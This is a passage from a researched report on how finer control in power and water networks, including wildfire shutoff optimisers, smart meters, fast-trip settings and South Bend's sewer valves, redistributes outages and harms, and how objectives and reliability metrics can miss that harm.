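They used a synthetic network of 73 buses and 120 lines, placed on a map of southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. They simulated 13 to 22 June 2021, a period of sustained high fire risk, using real forecasts of fire conditions and California's hourly demand pattern. For each day, the solver first found the best plan without considering fairness. It then searched for a fairer plan that balanced the total demand cut against an unfairness score, with remaining fire risk at most 5% higher than in the first plan.

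They tried three such scores, all based on a running total of the power each bus had lost, with older losses weighted less. One score was the largest cumulative loss at any bus. Another multiplied each bus's new loss by its past losses, so that cutting power to the same bus again carried a larger penalty. The third was the range between the largest and smallest cumulative losses.

| Objective | Demand cut over ten days | Fire risk removed |
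|---|---|---|
| No fairness | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Weighted by past losses | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest range | 43.7% | 92.5% |

Weighting by past losses spread the outages more evenly but reduced the demand served by one percentage point. The reduction was small because switching off many different sets of lines removes about the same amount of fire risk while cutting power to different communities. The tally of past losses also addresses a problem from the invented city, where a fixed ranking disconnected the same households every day.

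Minimising the range made losses nearly equal but more than tripled the total. Kody and colleagues suspect that the solver cut power needlessly at some buses to bring their losses closer to the largest one. Suppose switching off a line means that town A must lose 10 megawatt-hours, while town B could keep all its power. The range is then 10. Cutting 10 megawatt-hours from B as well would reduce the range to zero without helping A.

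The table somewhat overstates the difference between the two methods, because the range result comes from a run that gave unfairness three times as much weight. With less weight on unfairness, the range method behaved more reasonably.

### When fairness wastes power

Minimising the largest loss has a milder version of the same problem. In the example with two towns, B could lose anything from 0 to 10 megawatt-hours without changing the largest loss, so the objective does not favour keeping B supplied. Kody and colleagues avoided this by keeping the total amount of demand cut in the objective. Sundar and colleagues tested minimising the largest loss alone, which in the worst scenario cut about eleven times as much power as necessary. That is roughly what would happen if one load had to lose power and every other load lost the same amount unnecessarily.

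They also tested objectives that add up higher powers of each loss. In the worst cases they reported, the total loss increased about 100 times with cubes and more than 7,000 times with tenth powers. These plans cannot be optimal, because the best plan under any of these objectives cuts at most the minimum total multiplied by the number of loads, and there were only about ten loads. The solver probably failed in scenarios where the necessary loss was tiny.

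Sundar and colleagues prefer to minimise total losses subject to a required level of fairness, which an operator can set between 0 and 1. In the 6,610 scenarios where every level up to 0.9 was achievable, the worst-case increase in the amount of power cut was 24% at a level of 0.1, 142% at 0.5 and 402% at 0.9. This method has the advantage that stricter fairness never lowers the total, so an operator can see how much each step adds. But it can still force waste, because if a town is cut off from the grid whatever the operator does, the only way to reach a high level of fairness may be to cut power elsewhere too.

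*Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (Zhou, Zamzam and Bernstein, 2024) uses limits on individual areas instead. Its program minimises total load shed in a group of small connected grids, but limits how often and how much it may cut each block, the smallest area its switches can isolate. It also treats emergency blocks separately. These limits do not reward cutting a second block to match the first.

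### Switching groups or single homes

Of these studies, *Solving the fair electric load shedding problem in developing countries* (Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing granularity. The researchers simulated scheduled power cuts in Nigeria for 367 homes over 13 weeks (2,184 hours). No suitable Nigerian data existed, so they adapted summer records from homes in Texas, keeping only appliances common in both countries. In each hour when demand exceeded supply, a program had to disconnect enough homes to balance the two.

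One program disconnected whole groups of homes, choosing the group that had received the most hours of supply so far. Others disconnected individual homes in rounds, so that nobody lost power twice before everyone had lost it once. Two other programs used a solver to plan each day in advance. One maximised "comfort", which is high in the hours when a household normally uses the most electricity, and the other maximised the energy delivered. Both guaranteed every home at least 21 hours of supply a day and a minimum share of its usual comfort and demand.

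| Method | Total hours of supply, all homes | Hours for the worst-off home | Reported gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 629,534 | 1,609 | 695 |
| Single homes in rounds, by consumption | 647,439 | 1,764 | 1 |
| Single homes, most comfort | 717,031 | 1,920 | 123 |
| Single homes, most energy | 709,676 | 1,922 | 71 |

One of the figures for groups must be wrong. The period lasted only 2,184 hours, so a home with 1,609 hours can be at most 575 hours behind another. Even so, the worst-off home did much better with household switching, and the total rose as well. Cutting whole groups also tends to disconnect more demand than the shortage requires.

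This is good evidence that finer control can reduce both total and concentrated harm when the objective includes fair sharing. Both the group program and the rounds were designed to equalise hours, so most of the difference between them probably came from the size of the unit they switched. Oluwasuji and colleagues did not test the solver without its fairness limits. Without them, it would keep power on in the homes with the most comfort per kilowatt and could disconnect the same heavy users repeatedly.

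The solver's plans were less equal than the rounds but better for everyone. Under the comfort plan, the worst-off home had 155 more hours of supply than the best-off home had under the rounds. Part of the gain in hours came from disconnecting fewer homes, each of which was using more power. Total hours were 11% higher than under the rounds, but energy delivered was only 3% higher.

The comfort score is itself a proxy, and it can be wrong for an individual home. The program calculates it by dividing a household's usual consumption in each hour by its highest hourly consumption of the week. Suppose a home uses 3 kilowatts in the evening and 0.3 kilowatts at noon, when little is running except an oxygen machine. Its comfort score at noon is only 0.1, so the program treats noon as a good time to disconnect it. The guarantee of 21 hours of power a day limits cuts to three hours, but even that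 may be too long for someone without a battery.

### Whether leaving out fairness is an error

An objective that counts only total losses is not automatically misspecified. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, a review of recent research on local grids, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat maximising total welfare as one of several conceptions of fairness. Under this conception, a unit of benefit counts equally whoever receives it. The alternatives they describe include equal shares, shares proportional to demand or installed capacity, and rewards for each member's contribution.

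Whether the omission is an error depends on what the people responsible for the grid want. If a utility knows that coordination will mostly curtail distant solar owners, accepts this for 2% more usable energy, and compensates them, its objective reflects a deliberate choice of efficiency. If the utility never looked at who would lose, and would have rejected the plan had it known, the objective is misspecified. The solver would produce the same plan in both cases, so the plan alone doesn't show whether the objective is wrong. Regulation can settle part of the question, because regulators require network operators to give all consumers a level playing field, as de Carvalho and colleagues note.

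Compensation also works better for curtailed solar exports than for power cuts. The utility can repay a household's lost feed-in payments, but a payment after an outage does not undo the hours a medical device went without power.

The range objective for wildfire shutoffs is an error on almost any view, because it rewards cutting one town's power even when this helps no other town. The researchers added the term to make the plan fairer, but it is also an example of reward hacking, so adding a fairness term does not guarantee a better proxy.

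There is also no agreed way to measure what is lost for the sake of fairness. De Carvalho and colleagues find that few studies quantify this loss and that researchers often invent their own measures. Even the standard measure, the "price of fairness", has more than one formula. Sundar and colleagues divide the extra power cut by the smallest possible cut, while De Carvalho and colleagues divide the lost benefit by the greatest possible benefit. Kody and colleagues' fairness term raised the share of demand cut from 13.7% to 14.7%. The price of fairness was therefore about 7% by the first formula and, counting power delivered as the benefit, about 1% by the second.

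### What the network models leave out

Kody et al. and Sundar et al. both measure the loss at each bus (a location in the grid model) as an absolute amount of power. A town that needs 10 megawatts and a city that needs 200 therefore count as equally treated if each loses 10, even though the town has lost its entire supply and the city only 5%. Neither model includes data on who lives at a bus or what they use electricity for, so neither can show whether the people who lose power are the ones an outage would hurt most.

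The models also rely on information that many operators lack. Wei and colleagues note that the properties of local lines are often unknown or out of date, so they trained a controller that does not need them. The coordinated inverters on the 114-node network need an accurate map of the lines and frequent readings from every home, but Lusis and colleagues acknowledge that current metering systems report comparatively slowly. With poor data, the 2% gain could shrink or disappear.

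Test networks can also tolerate line shutoffs unusually well. The one in the wildfire study has so many generators and alternative routes that it could still serve more than 85% of demand after shutoffs removed over 90% of the fire risk. Kody and colleagues expect a real utility to switch off fewer lines. On a network with fewer alternative routes, sparing a town that had already lost power might also reduce the demand served by more than one percentage point.

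## Field records from electricity systems

Shortages and policy choices did much of the harm in the seven cases below.

| Case | Who or what picked the customers | Smallest unit | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas outages, February 2021 | Utility staff | One feeder | Stop the grid from collapsing |
| California wildfire shutoffs | Utility staff, using risk models | Part of a feeder | Prevent fires without needless outages |
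| California fast-trip settings | Automatic equipment on the line | Part of a feeder, in milliseconds | Cut the current before a fault starts a fire |
| British prepayment switching | Energy suppliers | One household | Recover debts |
| South African load limits | A meter enforcing the utility's limit | One household | Protect overloaded equipment |
| Colorado thermostats, August 2022 | Utility staff | One air-conditioning system | Reduce peak demand |
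| Australian solar curtailment | Each home's inverter, by fixed rule | One solar system | Keep the voltage within limits |

No program in these cases searched for the best customers to cut off and then acted on the result. California's shutoffs come closest, because computer models estimate the risk on each line, but people make the decision. The records are therefore weak evidence about autonomous optimisers, but better evidence about what happens when a utility can disconnect smaller groups of customers and about what utilities leave out of their objectives.

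### Texas cut whole feeders

During the freeze of February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, decided how much demand to shed. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the state lost 15,000 megawatts of generation in five hours, and ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. The total ordered had reached 10,000 megawatts by 4:30 a.m. and 20,000 by that evening, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Load Shed* (2024) explains that 20 transmission operators and the local utilities they supply chose which customers lost power.

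Most of these utilities worked with whole feeders, which they call circuits. San Antonio's utility sorts its circuits into three groups, according to Texas Public Radio (2021). It reserves one group for stabilising the grid's frequency and protects a second because those circuits serve hospitals, fire stations, police stations and military bases. Almost all the outages fell on the third group, which contains the remaining circuits. Texas Public Radio (2021) later reported that about 270 of nearly 700 circuits and nearly 400,000 of 866,000 customers lost power.

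Outages are supposed to rotate. Smaller Texas operators aim to cut off each group of customers for 10 to 30 minutes, and larger ones for an hour or more. In the storm, many operators had too few circuits left to rotate among, because operators had to shed up to 28% of the state's peak load, keep circuits carrying another 25% ready for automatic emergency cuts, and protect critical sites. Austin's utility had to shed more than 700 megawatts for three days, compared with 158 megawatts for six hours in a 2011 storm. It told the Austin Monitor that it had no other circuits to switch to.

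A hypothetical example shows how much the size of the switches could matter. If the circuits with critical sites carry 25% of the load, the utility can rotate outages over the 50% that remains after it also sets aside the emergency circuits. Customers on the remaining circuits are then without power 56% of the time, or more than 13 hours a day. If smaller switches separate the critical sites from their neighbours, and the sites themselves use only 5% of the load, the utility can spread the same shortage over 70% of the load. Those customers then average less than 10 hours a day without power.

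Austin had the kind of divide this arithmetic implies. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) reports that on the morning of 16 February, 8% of customers downtown had no power, compared with 62% to 77% in two neighbouring East Austin ZIP codes that have historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein told Skibell and Lee that customers who share a circuit with a hospital are "essentially freeloading". But some wealthy suburbs also lost nearly all their power, and there was no statistically significant link between income and outages across the city. In some ZIP codes with hospitals, more than half of customers lost power.

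Sharing a circuit with a critical facility also explains little of the statewide pattern. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate outages in small census areas. About 18% to 19% of people lost power in the areas with the smallest minority populations, compared with 33% in those with the largest. Having a critical facility lowered an area's chance of an outage by only about 16%, which is too little to explain the gap. This figure may understate the protection for homes on the facility's own circuit, because that circuit need not cover the whole census area. The satellite images also could not distinguish deliberate cuts from storm damage.

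One part of the disaster does fit the description of a wrong objective. The utilities' plans were meant to spare critical sites, but most of the natural gas facilities that FERC surveyed were not listed as critical. Utilities therefore cut power to some facilities that supplied fuel to power stations, which worsened the shortage they were trying to manage, though FERC could not determine by how much. The error was not the main cause of the shortage, since 60% of the generating units with gas supply problems had already failed or reduced output by 14 February, before any deliberate cuts.

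Finer switches would not have corrected those lists. An operator with a separate switch for every gas plant would still have treated an unlisted plant as an ordinary customer. The plant might also have lost the accidental protection that some plants got from sharing a circuit with a hospital.

Large circuits also force utilities to cut more power than they need to. In KUT's example, a utility must shed 1 megawatt but its smallest circuit carries 1.5, so about 100 extra homes lose power. That excess matters in a small emergency, but it is less than a tenth of a percent of a 700-megawatt order, so the larger benefit of small circuits is that they make it easier to rotate outages. Austin had doubled its number of circuits in the decade before the storm and kept dividing them afterward, but when KUT asked whether the city was now better prepared, a utility manager gave no definite answer.

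Large utilities could not readily have switched off individual households instead. Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas, told Skibell and Lee that the systems behind the state's smart meters could handle only a couple of thousand switching requests a day. At 2,000 a day, disconnecting the 219,000 Austin customers who were without power on 16 February would have taken more than three months. A bill in the Texas Legislature proposed that utilities plan rolling blackouts around advanced meters. Farmersville reportedly rotated outages house by house, which suggests that a small utility could do this by hand.

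### California narrowed its wildfire shutoffs

*Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk* (Vilgalys, 2023) describes how California's utilities decide which lines to switch off in fire weather. For each circuit, meteorologists, fire scientists and data scientists estimate the probability that it will start a fire and the damage the fire would do. If the expected damage exceeds the cost of an outage, the utility warns residents and switches off the line.

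The estimated cost of an outage is a rough proxy for the harm to customers. In the utilities' regulatory filings, the cost is proportional to customer-minutes without power, but in the calculations Vilgalys found in reports on actual shutoffs, it is proportional to the number of customers affected. Under the second method, a four-day shutoff has the same cost as a four-hour shutoff that affects the same number of customers. Neither method gives a household's sixth shutoff of the year more weight than its first.

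The largest utility, PG&E, cut off far fewer customers after 2019. The first two columns of figures below are from Vilgalys, and the others are calculated from his data. Customers are counted once for each time they lost power.

| Year | Customers cut off | Circuit shutoffs | Customers per circuit shutoff | Average length (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,987,783 | 1,458 | 1,363 | 56 |
| 2020 | 645,859 | 670 | 964 | 40 |
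| 2021 | 79,630 | 219 | 364 | 36 |

The number of customers affected by shutoffs fell by a factor of 25 between 2019 and 2021. Fewer circuit shutoffs account for a factor of about 6.7, and fewer customers per shutoff for about 3.7. Switching off smaller sections of a circuit could directly explain only the second factor. *California Utilities Shut Off Power for Fewer People* (Specht, 2022) reports that PG&E added switches that divide its circuits, and that the company says they played a big role. However, the lines PG&E switched off in 2021 may have had fewer customers anyway. The number of separate weather events fell only from seven to five, according to Courthouse News, but events differ in severity.

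Shutoff statistics need careful interpretation. At Southern California Edison, the average number of customers per circuit shutoff fell from 800 in 2019 to 157 in 2020, then rose to 965 in 2021. The utility's switching equipment could not have changed enough in a year to explain that sixfold rise, so the average must also depend on which lines the weather threatens or on how the utility records its shutoffs. Edison also cut off half as many customers in 2021 as in 2020, which looks like an improvement, but the total time without power rose by a third.

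PG&E has continued to narrow its shutoffs. Its *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2025) describes more dividing switches and 13 microgrids, which are small local networks that can keep critical services running during a shutoff. The utility updates its list of critical facilities monthly and asks public agencies to check it, but warns that the list may have gaps because it depends on what the facilities and agencies report.

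A utility that can shut off power in small areas may still cut off more people. *California's blackout dilemma* (LAist, 2025) reports that the number of customers Edison cut off rose from 34,000 in 2023 to about 137,000 in 2024, and to nearly 526,000 in 2025 by 1 August. Two wet years had left more vegetation to burn. Edison had also redrawn its risk maps and added 130,000 customers to the area where it may use shutoffs, a policy choice that increased its control authority without changing how finely it could target them.

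### The same communities, again

Only about a fifth of the circuits in Vilgalys's data had any shutoffs between 2013 and 2021. One of them, Big Bend 1101, serves about 200 customers near the origin of the 2018 Camp Fire. Specht counted six shutoffs there in 2019, five in 2020 and two in 2021 up to October. Most lasted one to two days, and one lasted four.

Measured by share of shutoffs, this burden became more concentrated. Big Bend's customers accounted for about 0.06% of PG&E's customer shutoffs in 2019 and 0.5% in 2021, roughly eight times as large a share. But they were better off in 2021, when they lost power twice, compared with six times in 2019.

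*System and sub-system energy resilience during public safety power shutoffs* (2024) found two broad patterns: rare shutoffs with a large impact, and frequent shutoffs that were shorter or affected fewer customers. One utility repeated shutoffs much less than the others, but each one did more damage. A utility that makes each shutoff smaller may therefore still often cut power to the same places.

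Fire risk explains some of this repetition, because wind and dry vegetation return to the same hillsides. Vilgalys tested whether it explains all of the repetition by comparing circuits with similar weather and population. At two of the three large utilities, shutoffs were more frequent on circuits where residents had lower socioeconomic status, and controlling for weather and population changed the results little. Across all three utilities combined, lines on poorer circuits also started more fires, so the utilities may have been responding to a real difference in risk. That difference could itself come from older equipment or less maintenance, which cannot be determined from public data.

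PSE Healthy Energy (2023), a research institute, mapped the shutoffs and found that they reached people at every income level. It argues that low-income communities find them harder to cope with. *De-energization as maladaptation* looked for shutoffs between October 2021 and September 2024 that coincided with temperatures of at least 32°C. These hot-weather shutoffs affected a fairly small share of all the customers cut off, but were concentrated in areas with more older people and more mobile homes. An objective that counts only customers, or only minutes, gives no extra weight to an outage that stops an air conditioner in a heatwave.

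The field record therefore supports narrower shutoffs, but only compared with the wide ones of 2019. The narrower shutoffs left fewer people without power, and nothing in these records suggests that PG&E cut power more often in places like Big Bend to spare everyone else.

### Faster switches on the same lines

The shutoff figures leave out a newer kind of outage, called "fast-trip", in which equipment on the line senses a possible hazard and cuts the power within milliseconds. PG&E began using fast-trip settings in the summer of 2021, after a tree branch hit one of its lines and started the Dixie Fire. Between 2022 and July 2025, the utility had 12 planned shutoffs and more than 8,600 fast-trip outages, according to Type Investigations' *Lights Out* (2025). The settings now cover about 40% of its distribution lines.

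Fast-trip settings act on a finer timescale but can cut power to a larger area. Protective equipment normally waits briefly so that a fuse closer to the fault can blow first, which limits the outage to one street. Equipment that trips almost at once may open before the fuse does and cut off everyone farther along the line.

The faster response prevents fires. PG&E says the settings reduced ignitions by 65% in 2024, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found an average reduction of 82% in 2022 and 2023 on the lines that used them. They also concluded that the settings can reduce risk as much as burying the lines, at a lower cost, even after counting what outages cost customers, including those with medical equipment.

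Nearly a million customers had at least one fast-trip outage in 2024, the most of any year so far, and the number of outages grew by about 20% between 2022 and 2024. Part of the increase came from hot weather and from more equipment with fast-trip settings, but outages per day of use also rose. Rural areas have seven times as many of these outages as urban and suburban areas, and rural outages tend to last longer. Fast-trip outages are shorter on average than planned shutoffs, but they come without warning.

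At Blackberry Oaks, an apartment building for older people on low incomes, the power failed 19 times in two years. One resident with lung disease has a free battery from PG&E that is too small for her oxygen machine, so in an outage she switches to tanks that last eight hours each. More than 48,000 people who need electricity for medical reasons had a fast-trip outage in 2024, about 21% of the 233,590 such customers PG&E serves, compared with nearly 18% of all customers. Medical need therefore made little difference to who lost power, as expected, since the equipment responds only to the state of the line. Some people are still harmed more than others, because more than 20,000 medical customers live along circuits with ten or more outages a year.

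Some of these outages were mistakes. The equipment uses electrical disturbances as a proxy for fire hazard, and PG&E could not identify the cause of about 40% of its fast-trip outages between 2022 and 2024. The share that the company itself caused, through faulty software or maintenance accidents, rose from 4% to 13%. PG&E acknowledged that some early settings were too sensitive. This is the wrong-measure problem described earlier, and adjusting the settings can reduce it without slowing the switch.

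PG&E's managers chose to accept more outages in exchange for fewer fires. That choice may well be right, particularly for rural residents, who would be closest to the fires. But the company's interests differ from theirs. PG&E can owe billions if its lines start a fire, while residents can claim for spoiled food or lost business only if negligence caused the outage. An objective that matches the company's costs would therefore give outages too little weight.

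Automation also reduced scrutiny. The state regulator fined PG&E $106 million over its 2019 shutoffs, partly because the company had failed to warn customers. The regulator requires an annual plan for helping vulnerable people during planned shutoffs, but not for fast-trip outages, on the grounds that it cannot regulate an automatic event in the same way. This supports the detection claim in one respect, because PG&E has to justify each planned shutoff but not each automatic one.

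### Switching single households

The clearest arguments for switching by household come from South Africa and Sweden. South Africa's electricity minister, quoted by Creamer Media, says that Eskom cuts off feeders because illegal connections cause local overloading. The minister says there is enough generation, since 530 megawatts would supply all the affected areas. Smart meters would let Eskom lower each household's limit instead of cutting off the whole feeder.

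But a meter limits only the power that passes through it. Chris Yelland, an energy analyst, pointed out that smart meters do not stop people from connecting ahead of the meter or bypassing it. Household limits could therefore restrain customers with working meters while missing the people causing the overload. More precise limits would not close this gap in control authority. Eskom's plans and device counts do not show how many hours of supply households gained, or how often a meter cut off the wrong household.

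*On Possibilities of Using Smart Meters for Compulsory Load Shedding* (Arafat, 2018) reports three small field tests in Sweden, in which disconnecting and reconnecting groups of meters had little or no effect on the quality of the local supply. The method would let a utility spare clinics, pharmacies, fire stations and vulnerable residents. In a separate simulation, where the utility still chose areas instead of households, better forecasts of local demand avoided unnecessary cuts for about 25% of customers.

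The Swedish tests also showed that the meters did not always report reliably whether their switches were open or closed, so a utility could believe it had restored a home that still had no power. If the wider grid failed after the cuts, the meters and their communication equipment would need enough battery power to receive the command to reconnect. Each open meter needs its own successful command, whereas an engineer can restore a whole feeder by closing one breaker.

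In Britain, a supplier seeking to collect a debt can remotely switch a smart meter from credit to prepayment, and a household that then runs out of money loses its supply. Suppliers need a court warrant to enter a home and install a prepayment meter by force, but they can switch a smart meter without a visit. After The Times reported in February 2023 that agents for British Gas had forced their way into vulnerable people's homes to fit prepayment meters, the regulator, Ofgem, had suppliers suspend involuntary installations. Its later rules also cover remote switching. They require a welfare visit and at least ten attempts to contact the customer, and they prohibit the switch for some of the people at highest risk.

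The welfare visit restores a check that the remote switch had made unnecessary. The worst reported cases involved people breaking in to install equipment by hand, so the harm did not depend on smart meters. Remote switching reduced the effort required and the chance that somebody would see who lived there. The suppliers' objective was also too narrow, because recovering a debt is worth little to society if it leaves a seriously ill person without heating.

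Disconnection also falls most heavily on poorer households elsewhere. In *Characterization and determinants of energy poverty disconnections using smart meter data*, Zhang, Qiu and Nock studied hourly readings from 5,318 homes in the southwestern United States over 34 months. The lower a household's income, the longer its disconnections lasted. The researchers identified these disconnections from the hourly readings, so more detailed measurement can help people find the harm caused by fine-grained switching.

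LCP Delta's *Smart ReStart Closedown report* (2026) examined how to prevent a second failure after a long outage, when heat pumps and car chargers all restart together. In its modelling, temporary limits on each home's consumption helped most. Britain's local network operators would need these limits, but they currently have no authority to send meters the command to apply them. Suppliers can send commands to meters, but network operators are responsible for keeping local lines within their limits.

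### Air conditioners and the right to override

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy raised the thermostat settings of some Colorado customers during hot weather and an unexpected power plant outage. These customers had volunteered for a programme that paid them $100 for joining and $25 a year. They could normally override a change, but the utility declared an emergency and blocked about 22,000 of them from doing so for several hours. Some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

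This was mild compared with a rolling blackout. Every house kept its lights and refrigerator, and the utility might otherwise have had to cut off whole feeders. The harm came from a shortage and from a human decision to remove the override. Removing it also took away the utility's only way to tell which homes had a baby or an ill person inside.

*Shifting Household Power Demand across Time* (Khanna, Martin and Muûls, 2024) reports a field trial in Delhi and Mumbai that shows how much a utility can achieve while letting customers opt out. Households received a remotely controlled switch for one appliance, usually an air conditioner. A program switched the appliance off for 30 minutes at a time, at most twice a day and eight times a week. Customers could rule out certain hours in advance, received a text message at least two hours before each switch-off, and could cancel it on their phones.

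The appliances used 60% less electricity during these events, and household demand fell by 8.5%. People did not offset the saving by using other appliances or by using more power afterwards. The saving shrank over the half hour as some people overrode the switch. In the early results, it fell from 73% of the maximum in the first five minutes to 45% by the end.

Here, control of one appliance reduced demand with little apparent harm to anyone, and customers could correct the program's mistakes about them. But the customers were volunteers, and by January 2024 only 734 of the roughly 250,000 people the researchers had invited had joined, so the results may not apply to people who would rather have refused. An operator facing a collapsing grid also needs a reduction that customers cannot cancel, which is why Xcel locked the thermostats.

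### Solar output at the end of the street

Project CANVAS, a 2022 study led by researchers at UNSW Sydney, examined homes in Adelaide and found the uneven curtailment that Lusis and colleagues had simulated. Inverters in Australia follow fixed local rules, with no central program. The average loss was around 1% of output or less, but a few homes lost as much as 20%. For a system that would produce 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a 1% loss is 80 kilowatt-hours and a 20% loss is 1,600.

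Fine control can concentrate a loss on some homes even when no optimiser selects them. The total loss is small, and without curtailment the network operator might have had to allow fewer solar systems, in which case some homes would have exported nothing.

### What the reliability figures miss

Utilities summarise outages with two standard averages. SAIDI is the average number of minutes without power per customer, and SAIFI is the average number of interruptions per customer. In the United States, both usually count only interruptions longer than five minutes, and a separate index, MAIFI, covers shorter ones. Britain generally uses a three-minute threshold. Utilities often exclude days of exceptional disruption from the averages they report, so the headline figure can omit a disaster like the Texas storm.

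With finer control, a utility can keep each outage under the time limit so that it isn't counted. Suppose a one-hour shortage forces a utility to keep one of its 15 feeders off at all times. Leaving the same feeder off for the hour counts as a 60-minute interruption. If the utility instead moves the outage to a new feeder every four minutes, none of it counts toward the American averages, although just as many customer-minutes are lost. The rotation would still be the better plan for most people, so a better index could reflect a real improvement as well as uncounted outages.

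None of the cases above shows a utility shifting harm into uncounted minutes. Even the shortest targets in Texas were 10 minutes, and the worst California outages lasted hours or days. Averages hide these long outages by spreading them across all customers. If Big Bend's 13 shutoffs lasted a day and a half each, they added only about one minute over three years to the average for PG&E's 5.6 million customers. PSE Healthy Energy (2021) likewise criticizes California's average outage time of a little over an hour for hiding planned shutoffs, which typically lasted almost two days.

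The reliability averages miss more when utilities limit what people can do with their power instead of cutting it off. A house at 88°F with a locked thermostat still has electricity, so its situation doesn't count as an interruption in either average. The same is true of a South African home that is limited to 10 amperes and cannot cook, and of an Adelaide home whose solar panels have been shut down. These limits usually do less harm than a blackout, and finer control makes them possible. But when a utility replaces blackouts with limits, its reliability figures improve by the full length of every outage it avoids, however severely the limits affect particular households.

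## Field records from water systems

Electricity operators have to match supply and demand at every moment, but water operators can store water in pipes, basins and reservoirs for hours or weeks, which often gives them time to correct a mistake. However, when they close a gate, the land below stays drier while the water behind the gate rises, so the gate setting often determines who floods and, in a drought, can determine who goes short of water.

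### How South Bend divides the space in its sewers

In many older American cities, the same pipes carry sewage and rainwater. Heavy rain can fill them, and the excess runs untreated into a river, which is called a combined sewer overflow. South Bend, Indiana, has about 35 overflow outlets on the St. Joseph River. At each one, a local sewer meets the interceptor, a large pipe that leads to the treatment plant. The old outlets used fixed thresholds set for the worst storms, so sewage could spill into the river while the interceptor still had room.

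Landers (2021) reports that South Bend began installing sensors in 2008 and automated valves in 2010. According to GX Contractor's *Project Profile*, the system grew to about 160 sensors but only 13 automated gates and valves, and operators can override it at any time. The valves gave the city finer control but also more authority, because they can hold back water that used to flow freely.

Lemmon, Wan and Li (2008) describe the original design in *Interim Technical Report on CSOnet Distributed Control Algorithm*. The controller maximises the flow into the interceptor, weighted by outlet, without exceeding the interceptor's capacity or letting any manhole flood. They prove that if the outlets' weights all differ and no manhole is at its limit, the best plan is nearly all-or-nothing, like the list of disconnections in the invented city. Outlets send all their water to the interceptor in order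 of weight, highest first, until it is full, so at most one outlet sends only part of its water.

Suppose three outlets receive 4, 3 and 5 million gallons in a storm, and the interceptor can take 8 million. Whatever the weights, 4 million gallons will spill. If the third outlet has the lowest weight, the whole spill happens there. The weights therefore affect how concentrated the harm is, but not the total. This matters less than it would for flooded homes, because all the outlets discharge into the same seven-mile stretch of river.

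The city's system works like a market. In an illustration from Fahey's *Reinventing CSO Solutions* (2018), space in the interceptor costs $3 a gallon. Two outlets bid $1.50 and $2, and a third that is about to overflow bids $4 and gets the space. If bids rise with urgency, priority can move between outlets during a storm, which fixed weights would not allow.

Both versions are meant to reduce gallons spilled, but gallons are an imperfect measure of pollution. In ABC57's *South Bend storm water overflow managed by 'smart' technology*, the head of the company that built the system said the first water to reach the outlets in a storm typically carries much of the bacteria that coats the pipes. He said the system did catch that water, but an objective that counts every gallon equally gives no extra credit for doing so.

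South Bend's legal targets had a similar weakness. A 2012 agreement with the federal government required the city to cut overflows to 46.9 million gallons a year. But the remaining discharge could have contained *E. coli* at 64 times the concentration Indiana's water standard allows, according to figures in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department, EPA and Indiana Amend Agreement*. The city and the regulators later agreed on a plan to treat almost all of that discharge to the state standard.

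### How much the valves reduced overflows

South Bend's overflows fell sharply. The table compares three years with similar rainfall, using Fahey's figures.

| Year | Rain (inches) | Overflow (million gallons) | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 42.0 | 1,432 | Fixed thresholds |
| 2011 | 41.9 | 890 | Sensors and first valves |
| 2014 | 39.9 | 410 | Sensors and valves |

South Bend puts the total reduction in overflows at 1,393 million gallons a year, from a baseline of 2,000 million. It attributes 462 million gallons of this to separate storm sewers, which it had built for about 3,000 of the 13,000 acres that its combined sewers served, by assuming that they removed a proportional share of the overflow. It credits the remaining 931 million to the sensors and valves, including any benefit from better cleaning. Sensor data did improve the cleaning, according to Landers, so some of the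 931 million gallons probably came from finer measurement instead of finer control. The baseline is also high, since overflows averaged about 1,610 million gallons a year from 2005 to 2009.

Simulations suggest that the control itself has a smaller effect than the city's credit of 931 million gallons, which is 47% of the baseline. The University of Notre Dame's *CSOnet Control System* reports that the proposed controller cut overflows by 24% to 40% in three simulated storms, compared with fixed thresholds. The simulated sewer line had 36 diversion points, whereas the city had only 13 automated gates and valves.

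Even a conservative reading supports the case for precision. The sensors and valves cost about $10 million, compared with $105 million for the other projects. Better data also let the city replace the remaining $713 million of planned construction with a $276 million plan that should capture more sewage. Under the old plan, one household in five would have paid 10% of its income for water and sewer services. Much of the benefit should therefore go to the people least able to afford their bills.

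### Where the held-back water went

In a City of South Bend announcement, the mayor explained that the valves store excess water in existing pipes and retention basins until the rain stops. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the system holds water back in areas where the rain is lighter. This uses spare space sensibly, but it raises the water level in some neighbourhoods' pipes to protect the river.

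The no-flooding limit is supposed to keep that safe, but in the 2008 design it is the level at which a manhole begins to flood. A basement drain can be lower than the top of a manhole, so sewage could back up into a basement before the water reached the limit. An earlier version of the controller sometimes caused local flooding where a valve had too little control over the flow. The limits in the running system may be stricter.

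Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison of basement flooding near the valves. Fahey (2016), in *Basement Back-up Program*, counted 207 sewage back-ups into basements in 2015, but a single year's count cannot show whether the valves caused or prevented any back-ups. The overflow figures are citywide totals, so they do not show whether some outlets improved more than others.

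Lawson-Fisher Associates' *Post-Flooding Investigation of Four Neighborhoods Along the St. Joseph River* (2018) offers some indirect evidence. The engineers received 200 responses from residents about floods in August 2016 and February 2018. Most said the water in their basements in 2018 was mostly clear, which suggests groundwater more than sewage. During that flood, the river reached a 500-year level and covered most of the outlets. Both floods came years after the city installed its first valves, so the survey cannot isolate the valves' effect.

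The same investigation describes how improving drainage in one area can burden another. In the Riverside Drive area, a 12-inch pipe restricts flow towards the treatment plant. The engineers suggested that a wider pipe might drain the neighbourhood faster, but advised the city to check the effect downstream first.

### Two dams above Houston

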